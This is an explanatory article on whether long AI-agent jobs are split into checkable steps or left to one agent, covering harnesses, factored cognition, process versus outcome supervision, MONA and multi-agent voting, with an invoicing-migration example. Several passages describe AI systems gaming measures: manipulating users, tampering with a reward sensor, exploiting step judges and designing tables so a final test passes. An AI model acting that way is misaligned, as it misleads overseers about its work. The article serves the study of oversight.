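# Splitting long tasks into steps or letting AI agents manage them, and what each means for human oversight

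## What is the difference between splitting a long task and letting an agent manage it?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools, such as running code or searching the web, and reading the results. Companies now give agents jobs that would take a skilled person days or weeks, mostly in software. There are two basic ways to organise such a job. In task decomposition, a person, a program or a model divides the job into smaller pieces, each with its own instructions and result. In internal management, one agent receives the whole goal, with no set steps, and plans, tracks and corrects its own work. The choice affects how much of the work an agent finishes, what the people responsible for it can inspect, and whether they see it early enough to change anything. Most real systems mix the two approaches, which are better thought of as ends of a range.

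### How an agent works

A language model only takes in and produces text, so opening a file or querying a database requires other software around it, which engineers call the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a message with no further request. That message may be one line reporting that the work is done, and the main product is usually whatever the tool calls changed.

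The prompt keeps growing until it reaches the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Harnesses get round this by replacing older text with a summary (compaction) or by starting a fresh agent with a written handover (a context reset), so a long task does not have to fit in the window. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats the number of steps a task needs and the amount of text a model can read as independent. It also reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so a result about an agent applies to the combination of model and harness.

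A subagent is an agent that another agent, or the harness, starts to do one piece of the work in its own context window. A checkpoint is a point at which work pauses until a person approves it or it passes an automated check. The trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions, tool results and written reasoning during a task.

The trajectory is easy to confuse with the outcome or the context window. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by reporting a successful booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The hosted service in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* logs every event and stores the log outside the context window, so people can still look up a step after it has dropped out of the model's view.

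### One job, done two ways

Suppose a company wants to move its invoicing system to a different kind of database, a job that would take an expert about sixteen hours. Google Cloud's guide to database migration describes the usual stages: defining the new tables, adapting the queries, copying the data, transferring changes made in the meantime, switching to the new database, and keeping a way to switch back. Adding a survey at the start and a full test near the end makes eight pieces of roughly two hours each.

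| Piece | Written result | What the checker looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Survey the old system | List of tables, of the programs that use them, and of the rules for tax and invoice numbers | Anything missing, such as a tax export that runs once a year |
| 2. Design the new tables | Script that builds the empty database | A place for every field |
| 3. Write the conversion rules | Document matching old values to new ones | Odd cases: credit notes, part-payments, foreign currencies |
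| 4. Adapt the queries | Changed code, with notes on any query that behaves differently | The same answers from both databases |
| 5. Copy the existing data | Report of counts and totals, old against new | Totals that agree to the penny |
| 6. Carry over later changes | Log of the changes applied | No payment entered twice |
| 7. Test the whole system | One month's invoices from both systems, with the differences listed | An explanation for each difference |
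| 8. Prepare the switch | Switchover plan, backup and route back to the old database | A route back that works |

In the split version, whoever does piece 3 starts from the approved results of pieces 1 and 2 and produces a one- or two-page document. Someone who understands the billing, perhaps an accountant, reads it before piece 4 begins. The checks in the table address real hazards. Google Cloud warns that a change made during the first copy can reach the new database twice, so an invoicing system could count a customer's payment twice. It also warns that databases differ in when an update becomes visible to the program that made it, so a query that looks correct can produce wrong data after the move.

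In the other version, a manager types one instruction telling the agent to move the invoicing system to the new database and make sure every invoice still comes out the same. The agent may well go through similar stages, though in its own order, and it may redesign the tables halfway through when the queries fail. The manager gets back a finished system and a short message. The conversion rules are in the code, but people will have read them only if they went looking. If the agent had permission to switch the live system over, it may have done that too.

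Checkly's *We Let AI Agents Rewrite a 92M-Message-a-Day Service in Go. Zero Incidents* describes a real job close to this second version. Checkly, which monitors websites for other companies, wanted to rewrite a busy service in another programming language. Its engineers first built a test suite that compared the new service's output with recordings of the old one's. They then gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a single instruction and the old code for reference. The main condition of success was passing the tests. The agent ran overnight and wrote about 13,000 lines of code. The engineers reviewed the code, had some parts changed, and later moved customers to the new service in stages.

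One mistake went unnoticed until the first deployment. The tests assumed three queues for retrying failed checks, but the live system had up to 18 in each region. The agent built its retry logic for three, and retries began failing almost as soon as Checkly moved its own internal accounts over. No customers had moved yet, and the service was working for the internal accounts a day later. A checkpoint on the queue design might not have caught the mistake, since the engineers who wrote the tests had made the same wrong assumption. When nobody inspects the steps, as in this case, people put their effort into defining success beforehand and examining the result afterwards. They also accept or reject the whole run rather than individual steps. When an earlier attempt with a different model fell short of the team's standard, the team threw all of it away.

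### Who sets the steps, who can see them and who checks them

In the eight-piece version, a person writes the list of pieces, can read every result, and approves each one before the next begins. A system can have any of these three properties without the others, so calling them all "splitting the task" obscures the differences between them.

The difference is who sets the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* draws what is still the standard distinction between workflows, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, and agents, in which the model directs its own process. This distinction concerns only control of the steps, so either approach can run with or without human review. A workflow with eight predefined steps can run from start to finish with only automated tests between them and no person reading any of the results, while an agent that plans everything itself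 can still stop at a checkpoint and ask for approval.

The gap is widest when the model does the splitting. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a Claude Code feature in which the model writes a short program that divides up the job and runs dozens or even hundreds of subagents. For the invoicing job, the model could produce exactly the eight pieces in the table, each with instructions and a result. Other subagents could check each result before anything reaches the user, which Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* presents as one of the feature's advantages. But the intermediate results stay inside the program, and the person receives one answer at the end, even though the job would look thoroughly decomposed on paper.

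The user can still follow the work. Anthropic's documentation describes a progress view that lists each subagent's instructions, recent tool calls and result, and the user can also open the file containing the program itself. But the user doesn't have to look at either, and approving the plan is also partly optional. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before each run unless the user has told it to stop asking for that workflow. In automatic mode it asks only at the first launch, and with permission checks bypassed it never asks. Once started, a run stops by itself only when an agent needs permission for an action or the user's usage limit runs out. A user who wants to sign off between stages has to run each stage as a separate workflow. For the invoicing job, that would mean eight launches, and the accountant would be involved again only if someone chose to split the job this way.

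In the opposite case, the model sets the steps but anyone can read them. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product at OpenAI for which Codex wrote every line of code. For complex work, the project keeps written plans, with logs of progress and decisions, in the same repository as the code. A person can follow the agent's steps there without having set them or having to approve them.

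### Where familiar systems fall on the range

A fixed workflow is the arrangement closest to splitting the task. In its simplest form, the output of one model call passes to the next, with a programmed test (a "gate") in between. In Anthropic's example, one call writes a document's outline, a gate checks the outline against set criteria, and another call writes the text. This suits jobs that divide cleanly into the same parts every time. The invoicing job fits only partly, because most database moves go through the same stages but the number of queries that need changing isn't known until the survey is complete.

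For jobs whose parts are hard to predict, developers often use a planner with workers. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes a large version built by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Planner agents explore the code and create tasks, worker agents each finish one task without regard to the rest, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser this way and wrote over a million lines of code. Fortune (2026) likened the arrangement to a software team, which is a fair description of the roles, though models fill all three. The agents wrote more than 140,000 lines a day, far more than a person could read as they arrived, so dividing the work into small tasks helped the agents but gave no one a practical chance to review each piece.

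A coding agent left to run overnight is at the managed end of the range. Lopopolo reports single Codex runs of six hours or more, often while the engineers were asleep. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an agent that was given an empty repository and told to build a design tool. It ran for about 25 hours without interruption and produced about 30,000 lines of code. The agent sets its own steps within such a run. People on Lopopolo's team may review the resulting changes but do not have to, and other agents do almost all of the reviewing.

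Even that team does a good deal of splitting at a higher level. Its engineers broke larger goals into building blocks such as design, code, review and test, and prompted the agent to produce each block. Where a system falls on the range therefore depends partly on how closely one looks, because a project divided into human-sized pieces can still involve long unsupervised runs within each piece.

### Expert hours are not running hours

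The sixteen hours in the invoicing example are the time a human expert would need for the job, which is different from the agent's running time. Researchers commonly state task length this way. The research organisation METR uses this scale for its "time horizon", the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can work alone for two hours. The expert is also assumed to be new to the project, like a contractor in the first week, so the company's own database engineer might move the invoicing system in much less than sixteen hours.

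According to METR, agents that succeed at a task are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. The difference can be much larger. In *MirrorCode*, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit almost perfectly in 14 hours. Epoch AI believes an unaided engineer would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Another run in the same test went on for 19 days without human intervention. The time an agent runs, such as a reported 25 hours, is therefore a poor measure of how hard the job was.

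If an agent did the invoicing job at four times an expert's speed, it would finish each two-hour piece in half an hour and then wait for a reader. With eight readers to wait for, it could easily spend more time waiting than working.

METR counts work as one long task only if it cannot be trivially split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The eight two-hour pieces of the invoicing job, by contrast, depend on one another. A rule about part-payments in piece 3 changes the queries in piece 4 and the totals in piece 5, and a mistake in that rule can pass through both if the person who reads piece 3 does not notice it.

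## Why would anyone want steps small enough for a person to check?

In the invoicing job, an accountant can read two pages of conversion rules and say whether they treat part-payments properly. If given thousands of lines of finished code instead, the accountant can do little except try the system out and hope the trial covers the unusual cases. Researchers who worry about more capable AI take this argument for small steps further. They expect people to give AI systems jobs whose results nobody can judge, even after trying them out, and they want another basis for trusting the work.

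### Building a strong system from small questions

The best-known proposal comes from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) explains that a model learns from a signal of how well it did. A program can compute that signal for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling pictures, but nobody can supply it for the design of a city's transit system because the results take years to appear. Developers would probably use an easier measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a system trained hard on that measure might learn to manipulate the users.

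Their alternative is iterated amplification. A person gets a hard question and several copies of the current model as assistants. The person splits the question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and the person combines the answers. The combined answer should be slightly better than one copy could have produced, so the developers train the model to give that better answer directly. Then they repeat the process with copies of the improved model. For the transit system, one copy might estimate the cost and another might look for groups of passengers the design serves badly. The person would decide how much each consideration matters, and no one would have to judge the whole design at once.

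Christiano and colleagues tried this on five puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program doing the splitting in place of a person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. They acknowledge that the puzzles don't show whether people can split real problems. The splitting also happens only during training. The finished model answers the whole question at once, perhaps by a completely different method, so an overseer has no intermediate steps to read.

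Ought, a research organisation, took up the question that the puzzles left open. It used the name "factored cognition" for breaking thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, done by workers who don't know the overall task. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which a person has fifteen minutes to answer a question, with help from 100 equally able assistants. Each assistant also has fifteen minutes, but they work so fast that their answers arrive at once. If every assistant has 100 assistants too, there are 10,000 workers at the next level down. Ought wanted to know which problems, if any, this many workers still couldn't solve.

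### Ten minutes each

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a modest version of this, tried with human programmers from September to November 2018. The 103 volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require some mathematics and a working program. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had seen neither. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem. The volunteers spent 48 hours in all, or about 288 turns, and solved four of the 40 problems they started.

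The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line bug was still in the code when the last of them finished. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and the program, which was too much to do in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and said that a few turns had been spent entirely on reading. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that required no knowledge of the larger problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

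Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays are probably less efficient for inexperienced players on this kind of puzzle. They ran no rigorous comparison with people working alone. A small group did much of the work, spreading it thinly over many problems, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. With practice, players might also have found better ways to divide the work. Still, players rarely had time in ten minutes both to understand the earlier work and to add to it, so progress depended heavily on how well an earlier player had defined the next task.

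### The argument for supervising steps

Christiano's proposal was about training one kind of system. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought later made a broader argument about what people should judge. Process supervision means judging or rewarding the steps of the work, while outcome supervision means judging only the result. Their *The spectrum* (2022) gives two reasons to distrust outcomes.

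One reason is that results often come too late to learn from. Developers can't wait thirty years to see how each vaccine policy turns out before training a system on it, but they get data on what keeps people watching videos almost immediately. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will become good at holding attention long before it becomes good at policy. The invoicing job has a milder form of this problem. If the move breaks a tax export that runs once a year, the company may not find out for months.

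The other is that a system can game a result. Any measure of success is a stand-in for what people want, and it fails once a system gets good enough at raising the measure without doing what they want. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that a capable enough system trained on a sensor's readings will eventually tamper with the sensor if that is easier than doing the job.

People can judge a step without waiting for results, because they can reason about whether it is the right thing to do. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed. If people understood the role of every part of an AI system, and had good reason to believe that each part would fill its role, the system might never learn to optimize for a flawed measure.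 Stuhlmüller and Byun call this safety by construction, though they claim only that it may avoid the failure.

The argument depends on being able to split a long job into short ones that make sense on their own, which its proponents call the fundamental problem. It also depends on people judging those short jobs correctly, which Ought (2020) had already tested in an experiment. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a true or false claim about it, supported by a small tree of subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against the claim. Judges then saw only one step of the tree and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

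The method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly with the best settings, which Ought chose after seeing the data. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Accuracy fell as low as 55% with other settings, and judges often disagreed widely about the same step. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim, but the evidence that they were adults was scattered through the rest of the review. Ought examined nine false claims that the method accepted under one of the looser settings, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence, a mistake people can make even when they read every step carefully.

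### Books and mathematics

OpenAI tested splitting on a more realistic job, summarising whole books. Judging a summary of a novel normally requires reading the novel first, which would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a program cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the book. Human labellers judged each summary against the short text it was based on. The researchers also rewarded the model for each summary separately, so a good final summary did not raise the rewards for the summaries it was built from.

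The system summarized 40 popular books from 2020, and people who had read the books scored the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, scores that the readers sometimes gave to human summaries too. On average, the model's summaries still scored well below human ones. Splitting the task did bring one of the benefits its supporters had hoped for, because a person who doubted a fact in the final summary could often trace it down through the levels to the original passage. But whole-book summaries scored lower than any of the individual pieces, because errors built up from level to level. In a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model reported a proposal of marriage. It had only that passage to go on, without the rest of the chapter, which makes the meaning clear.

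School mathematics allowed a more direct comparison of process and outcome supervision, because the answers are easy to mark and people can follow the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models at DeepMind on grade-school word problems. Some models learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Others learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Their reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. The two groups gave wrong final answers at nearly the same rate, 22.3% for the imitators and 23.5% for the others.

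Uesato and colleagues asked people to look for mistakes in the reasoning of solutions that had reached the right answer. They found mistakes in 12.4% of these solutions from the best model trained directly on final answers without human solutions to imitate, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. Checking only the final answer would have missed these mistakes.

These figures are rough because they depend on whether one rater or both had to spot a mistake. The 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, and the 3.8% anywhere from 0.5% to 7.1%. Surprisingly, reward models (which score another model's work) that had learned only from final answers agreed more closely with people's verdicts on the steps than with the final-answer labels. The lowest reasoning error, 3.4%, came from a model that first imitated human solutions and then learned from one of these reward models. So on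 simple problems, at least, a model could learn sound reasoning without people labelling every step.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2023, again in mathematics. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, they describe the reward model trained on individual steps as much more reliable than the one trained on outcomes. They hoped process supervision would give both better performance and safer behaviour, but they didn't know whether the result would hold outside mathematics. Both comparisons judged the steps as the model wrote them, so they don't show whether the written reasoning actually produced the answer.

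### Developers went back to rewarding results

Stuhlmüller and Byun predicted strong pressure in the opposite direction. Developers can almost always improve a system's score on a measure by training all its parts together on it, but the parts then gradually lose their separate meanings. In vision and language research, systems trained as a whole had already replaced more structured ones.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, its 2025 reasoning model, largely through reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. It reported that its attempts to reward individual steps had failed. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a given step was correct. When they used a model to judge the steps, the model being trained could learn to exploit the judge. That last problem weakens the case for process supervision, because a model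 can game judgements of steps as well as of results.

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes keeping reinforcement learning but limiting what it can teach. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, even many steps later, so a model can learn long plans that no person ever approved. MONA instead trains on one step at a time, and the overseer is meant to do the looking ahead. Training maximises rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the job.

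Suppose an agent learning to move databases leaves the field for partial payments out of its new tables, so the final test has no partial payments to compare and passes. Ordinary training would reward the bad design because the test passed. Under MONA, the agent's reward for the design depends only on what the overseer thinks when reading it, so the agent gains nothing from making a later test easier. The agent may still fool the overseer about the design itself, but *MONA* treats cheating within one step as the easier problem. The drawback is that training won't encourage an unusual step that would help later if the overseer can't see why it would.

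An update to *Thoughts on process-based supervision* treats MONA as a newer name for the idea that Christiano and Ought had promoted. Wu and colleagues had used a similar restriction when they kept rewards from passing between summaries. MONA drops one demanding feature of factored cognition, because its reward doesn't require the agent or the overseer to be ignorant of the rest of the job, as long as someone can judge each step when the agent takes it.

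### Do hard problems come apart?

The main objection to factored cognition is that many hard problems don't divide into pieces that people can solve without seeing the whole. To split a problem well, someone has to know which decisions will affect which others, and people often discover that only by doing the work. This is why engineers on a complicated product spend so much time explaining things to one another. The best fix for a hardware fault may be to change the software, or to drop a feature the customer never needed. Splitting the work into ever smaller assignments for more people leaves nobody who knows enough to notice such fixes. A general method of overseeing AI would also need splitting to work almost everywhere, since one piece that nobody can divide or solve may make the whole job fail.

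The book summaries suggest the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues point out that an early detail in a mystery may matter only at the end, and resentment between two characters may build through moments too slight to appear in any chapter's summary. A worker who sees only one chapter has no reason to keep such details. Letting a model learn where to divide the book, instead of using a fixed rule, might help with some of these cases, but Wu and colleagues doubt it would solve them all.

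Christiano and colleagues had already answered part of this. For their purposes, splitting only has to help a little, even if it is inefficient. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one, the model can learn from their better work and start the next round at a higher level. The copies can work one after another, so the job doesn't have to run in parallel. They also have no careers to protect or rival interests to manage. Human organisations have all these problems and still regularly outperform individuals.

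Critics accept that organisations achieve a great deal, but they see production lines and markets as cases where people happened to find a good way to divide the work, which doesn't show that every problem has one. They also doubt that removing office politics would help as much as Christiano and colleagues suppose. Much of what goes wrong in a large organisation happens because the right knowledge doesn't reach the right person, and well-meaning copies of a model could fail the same way.

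The reply that splitting only has to help a little works well for training, where developers may be willing to spend heavily on a slightly better teacher. It is much less persuasive for a company with a job to finish. If one agent can move the invoicing system overnight, few companies will pay for ten agents and a week of meetings to get a result 10% better, unless they value the checking itself. Stuhlmüller and Byun were counting on that. They expected people to switch to process-based systems for the most important uses if outcome-trained ones caused trouble, provided that somebody had made process-based systems good enough by then.

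Much of the disagreement is about how much of the whole each worker can see. The relay players had ten minutes, the film-review judges had one step, and the summarising model had one passage with summaries of what came before. A step can be small enough for a person to check without such severe limits. The agent that writes the conversion rules for the invoicing system can know about the entire job, and the accountant who reads the rules can also open the survey and the table design. The objection is much weaker against that arrangement. The film-review judges' most common mistake is still a danger, though, because the accountant will spot a wrong rule for part-payments more easily than a missing rule for credit notes.

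## How does a system split a task and put the pieces back together?

In the invoicing job, a person listed the eight pieces and an accountant read the results. A company can instead give both roles to models and let the harness carry results from one piece to the next. The software then has to write the plan, define what each piece should produce, pass on what the next piece needs, check the results, try again after a failure and combine everything.

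### From a request to a finished product

OneDayAgent, a harness for everyday tasks such as editing slides or compiling a report, goes through these steps in a fixed order (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, *OneDayAgent*, 2026). A model first reads the request and writes a plan of one to six subtasks, which run one after another. Each subtask has a title, a description of what it must accomplish and a list of the earlier subtasks it depends on. The plan has no separate field for a success test, so a subtask has one only if the model writes it into the description.

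An agent then works on each subtask until it submits a short answer and the names of any files it made. The next subtask starts with those answers and files, plus the original request for reference. The harness leaves out the earlier trajectory, which can be full of search results and false starts. If a subtask fails, the harness retries it up to twice. Finally, the model combines the answers and files into one product and checks it against the original request. If something important is missing, the model has three attempts to repair it without redoing the whole job.

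In one test, a user wanted changes to a slide deck about the language of flowers, including new text based on Wikipedia, a new picture and one slide fewer. The planner split this into research and editing. The research succeeded, but the editing failed with a file error. When the model combined the results, it reported the failure, and the final check found no presentation. The repair stage then made one from the text and picture that the research had produced.

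Zheng and colleagues ran the harness, with and without some of its parts, on 104 everyday tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, using the Chinese model GLM-5.2. With neither splitting nor a final check, the average score was 0.771 and a task took about 28 minutes. Splitting alone raised the score to 0.804 and the time to 38 minutes. The final check alone also gave 0.804 but took 30 minutes. Using both raised the score to 0.821 and the time to 54 minutes. The gain from 0.804 to 0.821 equals less than two full tasks out of 104, so it could easily be chance. The full version also did worse than the plain agent on 12 tasks.

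### When to make the plan

OneDayAgent writes its whole plan before doing any work. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a 2026 review of multi-agent systems, calls this proactive decomposition. In progressive decomposition, the system refines or extends the plan as results come in. Writing a complete plan first takes little compute, and a person can read the plan before work starts. Chen and colleagues report a study in which agents that planned everything first, and replanned only when necessary, were as accurate as agents that reconsidered after every action, and used between a third and half as much text. However, the study used well-defined data tasks, where few surprises were likely. A detailed plan for the invoicing job would be partly guesswork if it were written before the survey.

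A planner that directs workers can wait for the survey's results before it plans the rest. *ReCAP* (2025) describes a simple version in which a model writes an ordered list of subtasks, does only the first, and then revises the rest based on the result. Larger systems, such as the one Cursor used for its web browser, use separate agents for the planning and the work. The plan may still be poor. Chen and colleagues describe one system whose developers trained the planner separately because language models don't normally learn to write accurate plans.

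A system can also split pieces only when they prove too hard. *ADaPT* (2023) lets an agent try a task whole and divides it only if the agent fails. This raised success rates by up to 28, 27 and 33 percentage points on three sets of simulated tasks, including online shopping. But the agent has to fail first, and a failed attempt at copying a database, for example, may leave a mess behind. To avoid this, the planner in *TaReD* (2026) judges beforehand whether the available tools can do a piece directly, and divides the piece again if they can't. When a piece fails or its result is uncertain, control returns to the larger piece it came from, which can repair the work or make a new plan. On tasks in simulated everyday apps, *TaReD*'s success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than those of the methods it was compared with.

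Splitting a task into more steps does not always help. Chen and colleagues point out that elaborate decomposition can leave a step with instructions that no longer fit the work, and each extra step needs another handover.

### A manager, a worker and an auditor

LongHorizon-Harness, which Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed at Alibaba, adds an independent check to every piece. It addresses two weaknesses of a single long-running agent. Such an agent tracks the job in the same growing text in which it does the work, and it decides for itself whether each part is finished. If it wrongly decides that a part is finished, all later work builds on the mistake.

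Each round starts with a manager, a model that cannot view or control the computer. The manager keeps a list of requirements, files and facts, each marked as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It picks an unfinished requirement and writes a contract for it, with a goal, criteria for accepting the result, limits on the work and any relevant earlier findings. A worker with an empty context window then has up to 30 minutes to carry out the contract.

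Next, an auditor inspects the files, programs or screen with read-only tools. It reads the worker's report to see where to look, but it never sees the worker's trajectory. The manager marks a requirement as completed only if the auditor found evidence for it. The harness then discards the worker's trajectory, so only the list and the audit reports carry over to the next round. The loop runs for up to 25 rounds, but it ends earlier if the job is done, no permitted action would help, or the manager needs information or permission from the user.

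One test required screenshots of particular views of a data-processing program. A worker saved a screenshot under the right file name, but it showed the wrong view. The auditor noticed, and the manager created a new subtask to capture the right one. In another test, Claude Code working without the harness kept trying the same frozen dialog box for more than 400 steps. With the harness, the manager recorded what was still missing, and later workers collected it.

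Ma and colleagues compared results with and without the harness, using Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus model in every role. Tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write, and developers usually pay by the token.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Completed without the harness | Completed with it | Tokens used with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 114 tasks that mix graphical programs and typed commands | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
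| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks done entirely with typed commands | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 desktop tasks, typically about 1.6 hours for a person | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |

The first two comparisons are the most informative, because Claude Code did the work both with and without the harness. On OSWorld 2.0, the harness could also use typed commands, while the plain agent could only use the screen, so part of the gain may come from that difference rather than from splitting or auditing. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, completed 12 of 34 OSWorld tasks with the harness and 7 without it, but two of those 7 scored zero with the harness.

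The harness also did worse than the plain agent on the data-science and mathematics tasks in Terminal-Bench. Ma and colleagues explain that in some tasks the real standard for success is hidden, and a misread contract can lead to "a confidently verified wrong answer". The auditor has the original request, so it could notice a mistake in the contract. But in these tests the same model wrote the contract, did the work and audited it, and it could easily have misread the request the same way each time.

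### One move each

The most extreme example of splitting is MAKER, which Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and every one had to be right. On average, a model that gets 99% of moves right would make its first mistake after about a hundred moves.

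MAKER uses a separate agent for each move. Each agent is a call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with a prompt that contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agent returns the next move and the new position, which go into the next agent's prompt.

Several agents answer the same question independently, and the system accepts the first answer to lead every other by k votes. It throws away replies that are too long or badly formatted, because these flaws often indicate that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

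The chance of error is easiest to work out for the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Suppose each vote is right with probability p. A sequence in which the right answer wins despite w wrong votes must contain w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏpʷ. The second probability is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times the first, whatever the value of w.

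Every winning sequence has a mirror image, so the wrong answer's total chance of winning is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times the right answer's. The two chances add up to 1. Writing r for (1 − p)/p, this gives:

Chance that a step fails = rᵏ / (1 + rᵏ)

When rᵏ is small, this is almost exactly rᵏ, or ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The chance of getting all s steps right is (1 + rᵏ)⁻ˢ. If each vote is right 99% of the time, r is 1/99, and each extra vote of lead makes failure about 99 times less likely:

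| Lead required (k) | Chance that a move is wrong | Wrong moves expected in 1,048,575 | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | About 10,500 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | About 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | About 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | About 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds only about one vote per move. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting. GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, compared with one in a hundred in this example, so Meyerson and colleagues set the required lead, k, at 3. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

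Voting works best on very small pieces, because an agent's vote helps only if every move in its piece is right. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with 99% accuracy per move and the same required lead in votes, a run that gave each agent 100 moves would be about 2.7 times as expensive as one that gave each agent a single move. With 1,000 moves per agent, it would be about 23,000 times as expensive.

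### What the voting formula assumes

The formula treats errors as independent, so one agent's mistake on a move doesn't make the next agent more likely to repeat it. This was nearly true for most moves. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But one move in the full run took 18 votes. Some agents had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one. They chose the same wrong move but wrote down different resulting positions, so the system counted their votes as separate answers, and the right answer eventually won.

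More votes don't help if the model's most common answer is wrong. As the number of votes from one model grows, the accuracy of the majority answer approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026). If votes on a move are right only 40% of the time and the wrong votes all agree, the formula gives a 77% chance of failure with a required lead of three votes and 84% with a lead of four. A run of a million moves would probably fail if it contained even one such move.

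Using different models may not prevent shared errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) combined three models that each answered about 82% of questions correctly. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. The actual gain was about one percentage point, because the models tended to get the same questions wrong.

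The method also needs a right answer that the system can recognise. In the puzzle, each move has exactly one right answer under the given strategy, so the software can count identical replies. Two good designs for the invoicing tables might use different names and divide the fields differently, so the software would not count them as votes for the same answer. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but the model could be wrong too.

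Finally, someone has to know how to split the task. The agents received a strategy that determines every move, and a short ordinary program could have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, but they were testing whether models could carry out a very long plan, not devise one. In a small follow-up experiment, agents also proposed ways to split a problem and voted on the proposals. With enough votes, they got every multiplication of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of those with six digits. People have known how to split multiplication for centuries, so this is still a long way from planning a database move.

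### Wrong plans, lost details and pieces that don't fit

A planner can understand the goal and still leave out a step or put the steps in the wrong order. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls this a sub-plan error and notes that it gets harder to recover from as work proceeds, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the survey of the old invoicing system misses the yearly tax export, the new database may have no table for it and nobody will write a test for it, even if workers complete every remaining piece exactly as instructed.

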